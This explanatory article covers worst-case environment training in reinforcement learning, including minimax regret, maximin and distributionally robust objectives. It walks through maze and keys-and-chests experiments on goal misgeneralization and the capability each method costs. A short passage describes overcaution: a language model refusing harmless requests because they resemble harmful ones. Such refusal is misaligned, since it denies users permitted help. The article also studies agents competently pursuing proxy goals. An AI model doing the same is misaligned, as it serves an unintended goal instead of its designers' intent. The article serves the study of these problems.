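# How much capability is lost when AI systems are trained against worst-case environments

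## What is worst-case environment training, and how is its cost measured?

Worst-case environment training is a family of methods in which an adversary, usually a second computer program, tries to pick training situations where an AI system does badly. These methods are used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning ordinarily draws training situations at random from a fixed mix. Rare situations then make up a tiny part of training, and a system can fail in nearly all of them while its average score barely changes. An adversary shifts training towards those rare failures and away from the common situations in which people will mostly use the system, so the method may reduce the system's capability.

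### A mouse, a corner and two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. An environment is one maze layout, including the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese (reinforcement learning papers often say "level"). The mouse earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a next move, or into probabilities over possible moves. Its return is the total reward it collects in an environment. Later rewards count for a little less, so a shorter path to the cheese gives a slightly higher return.

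Suppose the designer expects the cheese to be in the top-left corner in 99 mazes out of 100. This is the nominal distribution, the mix of environments the designer expects or would train on without an adversary. The true goal is for the mouse to reach the cheese. Going to the top-left corner is a proxy goal, because it earns nearly the same reward in most training mazes. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a proxy-distinguishing environment, because a mouse that pursues the corner there can score badly on the true goal.

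If the mouse has learned the corner rule, it will run efficiently to an empty corner and stay there. This is goal misgeneralization, a term that covers only failures in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. A mouse that bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze has lost some capability, but nothing suggests that it has the wrong goal.

Ordinary training may not catch the problem because pursuing the wrong goal earns almost as much reward as pursuing the right one. If every maze is solvable, and ignoring the small bonus for short paths, a cheese-seeking policy averages 1 under the nominal distribution and a corner-seeking policy averages 0.99. Training seldom reaches a perfect policy, and a gap of 0.01 does little to steer it toward the right goal.

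### Three objectives

π is a policy, θ is an environment and P is the nominal distribution over environments. V(π, θ) is the policy's expected return in θ, and V(π, P) is the average of V(π, θ) over environments drawn from P.

The standard objective is maximum expected value, which asks for the policy with the best average:

max over π of V(π, P)

Domain randomization pursues this objective. It samples training environments from a fixed distribution, with no adversary.

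Maximin value ignores averages. It looks at the environment where a policy's return is lowest, and asks for the policy whose lowest return is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over θ of V(π, θ) ]

Minimax regret also concentrates on the worst environment but measures badness differently. Regret is the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the policy gets there:

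G(π, θ) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, θ) ] − V(π, θ)

The objective is then to make the largest regret as small as possible:

min over π of [ max over θ of G(π, θ) ]

People often confuse maximin value with minimax regret. The two coincide in special cases, notably when the best achievable result is the same in every environment (Manski 2019, *Econometrics For Decision Making*), but otherwise they can favor different choices. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) illustrates this with a planner who must give everyone one of two medical treatments and knows only the range in which each treatment's average benefit lies. Suppose treatment A yields between 0.4 and 0.5 and treatment B between 0.3 and 0.9, in any combination. Maximin selects A because its worst result is better. Minimax regret selects B because its regret is at most 0.2 (when B yields 0.3 and A would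 have yielded 0.5), whereas A's can reach 0.5 (when A yields 0.4 and B would have yielded 0.9).

In the mazes, every policy returns zero when walls seal off the cheese. An adversary that minimizes return would therefore choose such a maze, but one that maximizes regret would not, because regret is zero when no policy can do better.

### What the adversary may choose from

The two worst-case objectives, as written above, let the adversary pick any environment at all. A designer can give it less freedom. The ambiguity set, U, is the set of environment distributions from which the adversary may choose (many papers say "uncertainty set"). Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, means choosing the decision or model that does best under the worst distribution in that set. In terms of return:

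max over π of [ min over Q in U of V(π, Q) ]

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the set a size, ε. The set always contains the nominal distribution. It contains nothing else when ε is zero, and it grows as ε increases.

At that small extreme, the adversary has no choice to make, so maximin value becomes maximum expected value. Minimax regret does too. Average regret under P equals the average of the best achievable returns minus V(π, P), and the first term does not depend on the policy, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average return.

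At the other extreme, U contains every distribution over the environments. An average is never lower than the lowest value in it, so the adversary does the most harm by putting all its weight on the worst environment. This case gives the formula with "min over θ".

Most of the interesting choices lie between giving the adversary no freedom and giving it full freedom. If the adversary can raise the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner from 1% to at most 10%, the corner-seeking mouse's worst-case average return is 0.90, compared with zero under full freedom. Each percentage point the adversary adds lowers that mouse's average return by 0.01 and leaves the cheese-seeking mouse's unchanged. Gotoh and colleagues call this rate worst-case sensitivity when it is measured as the set of distributions open to the adversary grows from zero size (they work with expected cost where reinforcement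 learning uses return).

"Every distribution" here means every distribution over the environments that the designer can describe or generate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training can reach proxy-distinguishing environments once the adversary has identified them. If the maze generator can only put cheese in the corner, training against the worst case over its mazes won't prevent the agent from learning to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

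### Four kinds of cost

People who say worst-case training "hurts performance" can mean at least four things. The most direct is that the finished policy earns a lower return in ordinary environments, meaning it is worse, on average, at the job the designer expected it to do.

Learning can also slow down or stall. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that faces two kinds of task. In one, it stands at a T-junction and receives a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, but cannot see which turn is correct. It can only guess, so its expected return is 0, while an informed agent would get 1. No available policy can remove this regret of 1, which is called irreducible regret. The other tasks are solvable mazes with a reward of 0.9, so regret there can never exceed 0.9. An adversary that seeks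 the highest regret therefore keeps choosing T-junctions, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. The agent may then remain poor at the mazes, even though some policy would do as well as possible on both kinds of task. This poor performance comes from the training procedure, and a better procedure could in principle remove it.

Separately, worst-case training takes extra computation, because an adversary has to search for bad environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train three learners together: the main agent, a second agent whose performance is used to estimate regret, and the adversary that builds the environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a design that needs less computation, storing and reusing high-regret mazes, but a run in their simpler mazes still took about 80 minutes,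 compared with about 40 without an adversary. They kept the number of environment steps used for policy updates the same, so the extra time went on finding and rating mazes. Whether that time counts as lost capability depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with it. If they would have doubled the amount of ordinary training, the adversarially trained policy should be compared with one that had that additional training.

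Finally, a system may become too cautious and learn to treat ordinary situations as though an adversary had set them up. A language model, for example, may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The robust optimization literature calls the general problem conservatism, an older term for giving up ordinary performance to guard against distributions that are unlikely or impossible. Gotoh and colleagues note that critics have called distributionally robust optimization (DRO) too conservative because it optimizes for the worst case, and that this criticism is hard to answer without measuring the caution's benefit.

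Excess caution overlaps with lower return in ordinary environments, but a test can easily detect one and miss the other. For example, a model that had started to refuse harmless questions about household chemicals would probably show no drop on a mathematics benchmark.

### The price of robustness

The price of robustness puts the first of these costs, lower ordinary return, into a formula. Let π₀ be the policy with the highest expected return under the nominal distribution, and π₁ a policy that solves the worst-case problem for some ambiguity set. Then:

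price of robustness = V(π₀, P) − V(π₁, P)

Both terms use the nominal distribution, so the formula doesn't measure how much better π₁ does in the worst case. That improvement has to be measured separately and compared with the capability lost.

The capability loss can never be negative, since π₀ is by definition the best policy under P. It may not be a single number, because several policies can solve the same worst-case problem. Beukman and colleagues observe that policies with equally good maximum regret may differ a great deal in common environments. Training typically produces one or another depending on chance and its starting point.

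Whether protection lowers the average return depends largely on whether one policy can be good everywhere. For a mouse that sees the whole maze, going straight to the cheese is the best policy in every maze, so it has zero regret in all of them and is also the best policy under the nominal distribution. Compared with corner-seeking, it raises the worst-case return from 0 to 1, and the price of robustness is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for imperfect training. When the policy can observe which environment it is in, any policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret (ε here is a margin of error, not the size of a set) is also within ε of the best return under any distribution over those environments, including the nominal one. The price of robustness is therefore at most ε.

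Now suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese and has time to visit only one corner. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of mazes and in the opposite corner in the rest. The best policy on average always goes top-left, with an average return of 0.99 and a worst-case return of zero. If the adversary can freely choose the corner, the best worst-case policy picks a corner by tossing a fair coin. Its expected return is 0.5 wherever the cheese is, so the worst case improves by 0.5 and the nominal average falls by 0.49. More training would not recover that loss, because the mouse cannot tell which kind of maze it is in.

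In the same example, the capability loss depends heavily on the ambiguity set. If the adversary is limited to putting the cheese in the unusual corner in fewer than half the mazes, always going top-left remains the best worst-case policy and the capability loss is zero. Once the limit passes one half, the loss jumps to 0.49.

By the formula, worst-case training cannot improve average performance when training is perfect and the nominal distribution is correct, but experiments meet neither condition. Researchers usually can't compute π₀, so they substitute the policy that ordinary training produced. Training against an adversary can produce a better policy than that one if the adversary chooses a better sequence of training tasks. An adversary that seeks regret tends to choose tasks that are hard for the agent but still solvable, and to make them harder as the agent improves. Dennis and colleagues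 found that agents trained this way did better in new, hand-designed environments than agents trained by domain randomization. This is evidence that the adversary's choice of tasks helps agents learn, but it doesn't directly establish a gain on average, because hand-designed test mazes are not draws from a nominal distribution.

The other possible source of gain is error in the nominal distribution. Designers often estimate this distribution from limited data, and a policy that hedges against errors in the estimate may do better on new cases. Gotoh and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say that it is not guaranteed and that any advantage is likely to be small.

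### From Wald and Savage to AI alignment

These objectives are much older than the training methods. Abraham Wald developed statistical decision theory between 1939 and his 1950 treatise. Manski explains that Wald turned to the worst case out of concern about prior probabilities, since a decision maker with no credible distribution over the possible states of the world cannot maximize an average. Wald considered a minimax solution (maximin, when the quantity is a gain) generally reasonable in that position. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) traces this idea's influence on stochastic programming and robust convex optimization, where the goal is the best decision given the worst parameter values in a set.

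Worst-case rules were criticized early on as too cautious. In 1951, Leonard Savage objected that one such rule, maximin, was "ultrapessimistic" and could leave a person acting as if completely ignorant, however much evidence they had. Manski confirms this for medical trials, where the trial data don't affect the rule's choice, whatever they show. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes maximin as "intentionally ultra-conservative".

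Savage's alternative was minimax regret, but Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that removing an option nobody would have picked can change which of the remaining options this rule selects. Manski does not think this disqualifies the rule, because he judges it by its effect on welfare, and this sensitivity does not lead it to choose an option that some other option beats in every case. For training, Chernoff's point means at least that regret depends on which policies are counted as available when calculating the best achievable return.

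In a 2018 discussion of worst-case performance, Paul Christiano argued that good average behaviour on the training distribution is not enough if a powerful AI system could quickly do irreversible damage. One remedy was to train an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophes, then add those inputs to the system's training. Christiano separated benign failures, in which a system copes poorly with something new, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal, and thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure. Training a system never to pursue the wrong goal may sacrifice much less capability than training it never to do badly at anything.

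In the discussion *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, one participant predicted that no defence against even a fairly restricted adversary would keep good test accuracy. A project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to make language models robust prompted this comment. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores a different approach, which is to estimate the probability of a rare disaster without first finding an input that triggers it.

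In 2020, Dennis and colleagues explicitly linked the old decision rules to the choice of training environments. They matched domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, an adversary that minimizes return to Wald's rule, and their own regret-seeking adversary to Savage's. They wanted agents that would cope with unfamiliar environments, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Savage's rule to stop the mouse from learning to treat the corner as its goal.

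## Does an adversary that picks environments remove proxy goals, and what did it cost in tests?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in small mazes, a regret-seeking adversary usually kept agents from learning the proxy goal when ordinary training did not. The agents stayed good at ordinary mazes, but training took about twice as long. The adversary also has to estimate regret, and in the most complicated of the three tasks, a poor estimate left one kind of agent worse at the true goal than agents trained without an adversary.

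The tasks come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which reported the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the far right end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

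That cure depends on somebody guessing that the coin's position is the problem, which isn't easy. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, and found that shape tended to matter more. A designer who relied on either result alone might vary the wrong feature. An adversary that searches for high regret removes the need to guess, provided that the environment generator can vary the relevant feature.

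### Two theorems about near-optimal training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the problem with four numbers. α is the share of proxy-distinguishing environments in training, and β is their share in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. C measures how badly the proxy goal can go wrong, on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1. In a proxy-distinguishing environment, at least one policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal. In all other environments, every policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly is also optimal for the true goal. ε is the training error, which is how far from the best possible score training may stop.

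Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy π satisfies both of these conditions:

V(π, training) ≥ best average return in training − ε

V(π, deployment) < best average return in deployment − βC

In deployment this policy also pursues the proxy goal perfectly, so its failure is goal misgeneralization and not clumsiness.

The proof constructs the policy to pursue the proxy goal perfectly in every environment. On the true goal, the policy loses nothing in ordinary environments and more than C in each proxy-distinguishing one. Proxy-distinguishing environments make up only a share α of training, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so it loses at most α on average, which is within the permitted error ε. In deployment, they make up a share β, so it loses more than β × C on average. For example, if α is 1%, ε is 0.02, β is 90% and C is 0.8, the policy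 loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

Theorem 2 proves the guarantee for minimax regret described earlier. A policy that can see which environment it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every environment, so its average regret in deployment is also at most ε. With the same numbers as before, it loses at most 0.02 in deployment, whatever the values of α, β and C.

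This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of minimax regret, because the same ε is much harder to reach for maximum regret than for average regret. For example, a cheese-seeking mouse that gets stuck in one maze out of 1,000 and is otherwise perfect has an average regret of about 0.001, well below a target of 0.02. But its maximum regret is about 1, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. The theorem's protection therefore requires harder training, which must produce a mouse that performs nearly perfectly in every maze.

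Protection against every possible shift requires meeting that standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best average return under every distribution must be within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret. But a designer who worries about a few plausible proxy goals needs less than this, because a policy can fail in some environments while still pursuing the right goal, like the mouse that gets stuck in one odd maze while looking for cheese.

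The adversary may also fail to find the environment with the highest regret. If it always finds one whose regret is within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. With η = 0.3, a guarantee of 0.02 would become 0.32.

Theorem 1 shows only that the bad policy is possible, and ordinary training might still avoid it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a reason to think that it often won't. They trained a mouse without an adversary in a simplified version of the cheese task, an open grid with no inner walls. The policy improved in jumps. In the run they describe in most detail, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region while collecting any cheese it could pass through on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. If they had stopped the run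 early, they would have had a corner-seeking mouse, even though the corner was a poor guide because they had placed the cheese at random in 60% of the grids.

Their explanation is that learning trades regret against complexity, and that a simple policy with higher regret can win until the agent has seen enough data. In their idealized model, the change comes when the number of episodes n reaches a critical value n*:

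n* / log n* = (extra complexity of the better policy) / (extra regret of the simpler policy)

This suggests how an adversary could help without changing the learning algorithm. If it raises the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner from 0.1% to 10%, the corner-seeking policy's average regret grows about a hundredfold. If the difference in complexity stays the same, n*/log n* falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the mouse stops heading for the corner much sooner. But the formula describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely real training follows it.

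### How the adversaries work

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization, which trained the agent on a new batch of mazes in each cycle, with two adversarial methods.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, introduced the simpler adversary, robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥. It does not design mazes. It keeps a store of the ones that the agent handles badly, and works as follows:

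1. The program decides at random whether to screen new mazes or train on stored ones. In the runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it screened about twice as often as it trained.
2. To screen, it generates mazes from the same mix that domain randomization would use, lets the agent play them, and estimates the agent's regret in each. The agent does not learn from these games.
3. To train, it picks mazes from a store of up to 4,096, favouring those with the highest estimated regret. The agent plays them and updates its policy, and the program revises its estimates.
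4. After either step, mazes with high estimated regret stay in the store and displace the others.

Jiang and colleagues show why it helps that the agent learns nothing while screening. Suppose the agent trains on the regret-seeking adversary's mazes with probability p and on random mazes the rest of the time. At equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its own strategy, the agent's worst-case regret may exceed the lowest possible value by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of returns. For p = 0.9 and returns between 0 and 1, that is 0.2. If the agent never learns from random mazes, the excess disappears. Real training need not reach an equilibrium, but they also found that agents trained this way, on less data, did better in unfamiliar mazes and on unfamiliar race tracks.

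PLR⊥ can only replay mazes that its generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced *ACCEL*, which also creates mazes by editing existing ones. After each training cycle, it makes small random edits to the mazes the agent has just trained on, lets the agent play the edited versions, and stores those with high estimated regret. The method assumes that regret varies smoothly, so a slightly altered version of a difficult maze is usually difficult too.

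In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the edits ACCEL could make. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position, but not the cheese. ACCEL therefore could not turn an ordinary maze into one that distinguished the proxy goal from the intended goal. It could only make more of these rare mazes once the generator had produced one.

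Both adversaries need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best achievable return, and that is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimators. One subtracts the agent's current average return in a maze from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This works in any task, but it can miss high regret. If a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, its highest and average returns there are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero when its true regret is close to 1. The estimate can rise only after the mouse happens to reach the cheese.

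The other estimator replaces the agent's best past return with the true maximum, which a graph algorithm calculates for each maze. It stands in for better estimators that might be developed.

### Where each method failed

All three tasks use a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls. Cheese in the Corner is the mouse task described earlier. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a square, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. An episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that reaches the dish first can't go on to the cheese.

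Keys and Chests is harder. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Proxy-distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that has learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves wastes time collecting ones it will never use.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and then tested each agent on proxy-distinguishing levels. The approximate results for domain randomization and for the strongest adversary were:

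| Task | Share below which domain randomization failed | ACCEL with exact maximum returns | Minutes per run, without and with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | succeeded at every positive share tested | 40 and 80 |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | succeeded at every positive share tested | 40 and 80 |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | succeeded at every positive share tested | 60 and 110 |

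The failing agents were still competent. They did well in ordinary levels, and in levels that separated the proxy goal from the intended one, they did well on the proxy goal by reaching the corner or the dish, or by carrying too many keys.

The other adversarial combinations fell between these extremes, apart from a failure in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of the mazes were proxy-distinguishing, and some succeeded at lower shares, but each also failed once the share was low enough. PLR⊥ with the estimator based on past returns was generally the least robust, which makes sense because it can't copy a rare maze or reliably identify one.

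ACCEL succeeded even when only 0.001% of new mazes came from the generator that moves the cheese. If each of the 256 mazes that the program runs in parallel is new in every screening cycle, that is about 16 of the about 1.6 million mazes generated in a full run of the corner task. Domain randomization would show the agent each of those 16 mazes once, while ACCEL can store them, edit them and train on the results for as long as the agent's regret stays high.

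When the generator produced no proxy-distinguishing mazes (α = 0), the restricted version of ACCEL had none to multiply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried edits that could move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. An intermediate version could also move the cheese, but it gave each edited maze a random cheese position only with probability α and otherwise put the cheese back in the corner. It did worse than the version that left the cheese alone, presumably because its edits kept turning rare mazes back into common ones. The range of environments an adversary can reach by editing may therefore matter more than how often the original generator produces the right kind.

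In a related test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in the rare mazes to a square region next to the top-left corner, then tested the mouse with cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did poorly for every region size, while the adversarial methods succeeded in some cases. Langosco and colleagues had seen a similar result without an adversary when they placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner in every training maze. Their agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

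Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 mazes with identical walls and the same starting position, differing only in where the cheese was. Some adversarially trained agents had mostly stopped going to the corner but still did badly when the cheese was in particular positions. These agents had not reached the near-zero maximum regret that Theorem 2 requires. This is encouraging, because it suggests that training can mostly remove a proxy goal without meeting that requirement, but it also means that the theorem alone does not explain the experimental success.

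The results for Cheese on a Dish also need caution, because the experimenters set up the task to encourage failure. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object, and they gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one. When they gave the dish a single grid, every method, including domain randomization, was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding grids made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue the dish, but hardly affected the adversarial methods. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an adversary can overcome a strong pull towards a proxy goal, but little evidence of how often such a pull arises by accident.

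### What the protection cost

The most important loss would be worse performance in ordinary levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not find this. In both cheese tasks, all methods achieved high return on ordinary mazes at every value of α. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except in the baseline where every training level was proxy-distinguishing. Those agents never saw a level with few keys and many chests in training, and they did worse on such levels.

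That exception shows how worst-case training could damage ordinary performance even when a single policy can do well everywhere. An adversary that fills training with rare environments may leave the agent too little practice in common ones. Regret-seeking adversaries have a check against this, because if the agent gets worse at ordinary levels, its regret there rises and those levels return to the store, as long as the generator keeps producing them. An adversary that minimizes return has no such check, and agents trained against one in the same mazes performed badly even on ordinary levels.

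These mazes favour a small loss of capability, though. The agent sees the whole maze, so Theorem 2 limits the capability lost to robustness to at most ε for any policy that meets its conditions (the limit is weaker when the agent cannot see which environment it is in). The reward for reaching the cheese was also correct in every maze the adversary could pick. And the tasks are small enough that one network can apparently learn both the common and the rare cases, so getting better at one need not make it worse at the other. A system that has to perform thousands of different tasks might not have that much spare capacity.

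Small losses would be hard to see, because an agent that already solves nearly every ordinary maze can get somewhat worse without a visible change in its score. Slower routes also lower the score very little. At the discount factor used in training, 0.999 per step, a mouse that takes 20 unnecessary steps loses only about 2% of its reward. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large loss of ordinary capability in such mazes, but only weak evidence about a loss of one or two percent.

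Training with the adversary did take more computation. Run time roughly doubled, which probably understates the extra play. For every training cycle, PLR⊥ ran about two screening cycles, and ACCEL ran one screening cycle and one editing cycle. In both, the agent played roughly three times as many steps as it learned from. Run time only doubled, presumably because updating the network also takes time and the adversary adds no updates. In tasks where playing an episode takes much longer than updating the network, such as those with a physical robot or a slow simulator, run time could come closer to tripling.

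Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Cheese on a Dish to test whether ordinary training would work as well as adversarial training if given the same computation. They ran domain randomization for 1,500 million steps instead of the standard 200 million. When 0.1% of the mazes were proxy-distinguishing, the longer training gradually stopped the mouse from chasing the dish. The extra steps helped less as that share fell. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did not match what most adversarial methods had achieved in 200 million.

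At the speed of the shorter runs, 1,500 million steps of domain randomization would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for an adversarial run. So for very rare mazes, adversarial training was both faster and more effective. For moderately rare mazes, a developer could have trained for longer with domain randomization instead. The comparison rests on three runs per setting in a single task, the one where domain randomization was already most robust.

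Training normally at first and adding the adversary only near the end might also save computation, but it could leave proxy goals partly in place. Brown and Young trained 96 agents to reach one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents still tended to pursue features of the first object, even features that the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. A mouse that has already learned to like corners might likewise keep some of that preference through a late round of adversarial training. This is only a suggestion, because Brown and Young did not use an adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used theirs from the start, so their results do not show that a late one would work.

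### When the adversary misjudges regret

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimator based on past returns did worse than domain randomization on proxy-distinguishing levels. It therefore gave less protection against proxy goals, even though training took 110 minutes instead of 60.

The trouble came from that estimator, which misses regret when the agent has never done well on a level. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent could quickly open all three chests but has never opened more than one because it spends its time collecting keys. Its best past return and current return are both about 1, so its estimated regret is close to zero, although its true regret is nearly 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return in such levels by luck, because chests are scarce. In ordinary levels, which have ten chests, lucky runs are probably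 more common and raise the best past return above what the agent usually gets.

An adversary with this estimator can therefore treat the levels that matter most as ones the agent has already mastered. In the two cheese tasks, both adversaries chose proxy-distinguishing mazes much more often than the generator produced them. When past returns guided their choices in Keys and Chests, this increase did not occur. ACCEL was hurt more than PLR⊥, apparently because editing and multiplying levels also multiplied the estimator's errors.

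With exact maximum returns, ACCEL succeeded in Keys and Chests at every positive share tested, so the algorithm itself was not the problem. But calculating those returns meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. That is feasible on a small grid with a few objects, but not in most tasks that people would want an AI system to perform.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest improving the estimates by training a separate policy to find out what return is achievable, as Dennis and colleagues did with their second agent. This takes more computation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Its own estimator identified such levels better, and combining it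 with a new level generator gave the largest advantage over existing methods as environments grew. The method was designed to improve general performance in unfamiliar environments, and it is unknown whether the estimator would also have caught the key-hoarding agent.

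## Does it matter whether the adversary lowers reward or raises regret?

The loss of capability can be small or severe depending on the adversary's objective. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, agents stayed good at ordinary levels when the objective was high regret, but not when it was low return. Part of this difference came from a failure of training, but even a perfectly trained agent would behave differently under the two objectives.

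### When minimax regret costs nothing

As noted earlier, minimax regret is free for a perfectly trained agent that can see which environment it is in, as long as it can also learn the best response to each one. A single policy can then join together the best policies for all the environments, so doing better in one never means doing worse in another. In symbols:

max over π of [ average over θ of V(π, θ) ] = average over θ of [ max over π of V(π, θ) ]

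The left side is the best average a single policy can achieve, and the right side is the average for an agent that could switch to the best policy for each environment. The left side can never be larger than the right. Here the two are equal, so reaching zero regret everywhere does not lower the average.

The equality can fail if the agent can't see a fact that matters, such as where the cheese is, or if its network is too small to learn a good response to every environment.

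Maximizing the worst-case return (maximin) offers no such guarantee, even when the agent can observe everything. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. The worst-case return can't exceed 0.1, so a policy that earns 0.1 in both environments is maximin, and so is one that earns 1 in A and 0.1 in B. If A makes up 90% of the nominal distribution, a maximin policy's average return could be anything from 0.10 to 0.91. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the poorest environments limit the worst-case return and a maximin policy may earn only that much everywhere else.

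### Two environments that look alike

Now suppose the agent can't tell A from B. Action a gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while action b gives 0 in A and 0.1 in B. Let p be the probability that the agent plays a.

The average return is 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Minimax regret minimizes the larger of the agent's two regrets, which are 1 − p in A and 0.1p in B. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Maximin value maximizes the lower of the two returns, which are p in A and 0.1(1 − p) in B. The lower return is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

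| Objective | Probability of a | Return in A | Return in B | Highest regret | Average return | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Maximin value | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Under maximin, the agent gives up about 90% of the achievable average to raise its return in B from 0 to 0.09. The return in B is low whatever the agent does, so B remains the worst case until the agent has given up nearly all the return it could get in A. Under minimax regret, the agent mostly plays a, because it can gain or lose ten times as much in A as in B.

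Minimax regret is still not a good tradeoff here, because it lowers the highest regret by only 0.009 and lowers average reward by 0.08. Always playing a gets more reward on average than either worst-case policy unless B makes up more than about 91% of environments, which is nine times the designer's estimate of 10%.

### What happened when the adversary sought low return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maximin training by replacing the estimated regret in three adversaries with the negative of the agent's latest average return. The adversaries were PLR⊥, which replays stored mazes, and two versions of ACCEL, which also edits them. The researchers ran all three in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests.

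For most training mixes in the cheese task, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes from the generator. The unsolvable share of the store fell to about half as mazes with the cheese away from the corner became more common, probably because walls seal off a corner more easily than a square in the middle of the grid.

An agent cannot earn a reward in an unsolvable maze, so it learns nothing from training there. The store also held solvable mazes in which the agent had not yet found the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents failed mainly because they never received a reward to learn from.

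The maximin objective did not rule out this result. Once some mazes are unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so a mouse that never moves scores as well under this objective as one that solves every solvable maze. Even perfect maximin training could therefore have produced an excellent mouse only by luck.

Removing unsolvable mazes would help in some tasks. In the cheese task, an episode lasts at most 128 steps, so a mouse that takes the shortest path earns at least 0.88 in any maze it can solve in time, and a maximin policy would have to earn about that much in every remaining maze. Removing unsolvable levels would help less in Keys and Chests, because some solvable levels have only one chest within reach. An agent that opened one chest in every level could satisfy maximin, even though most levels would let it open three.

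Dennis and colleagues show that minimax regret avoids this trap when success and failure are far enough apart. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is never larger than the spread within a group, while any policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap. A minimax regret policy must therefore succeed wherever success is possible.

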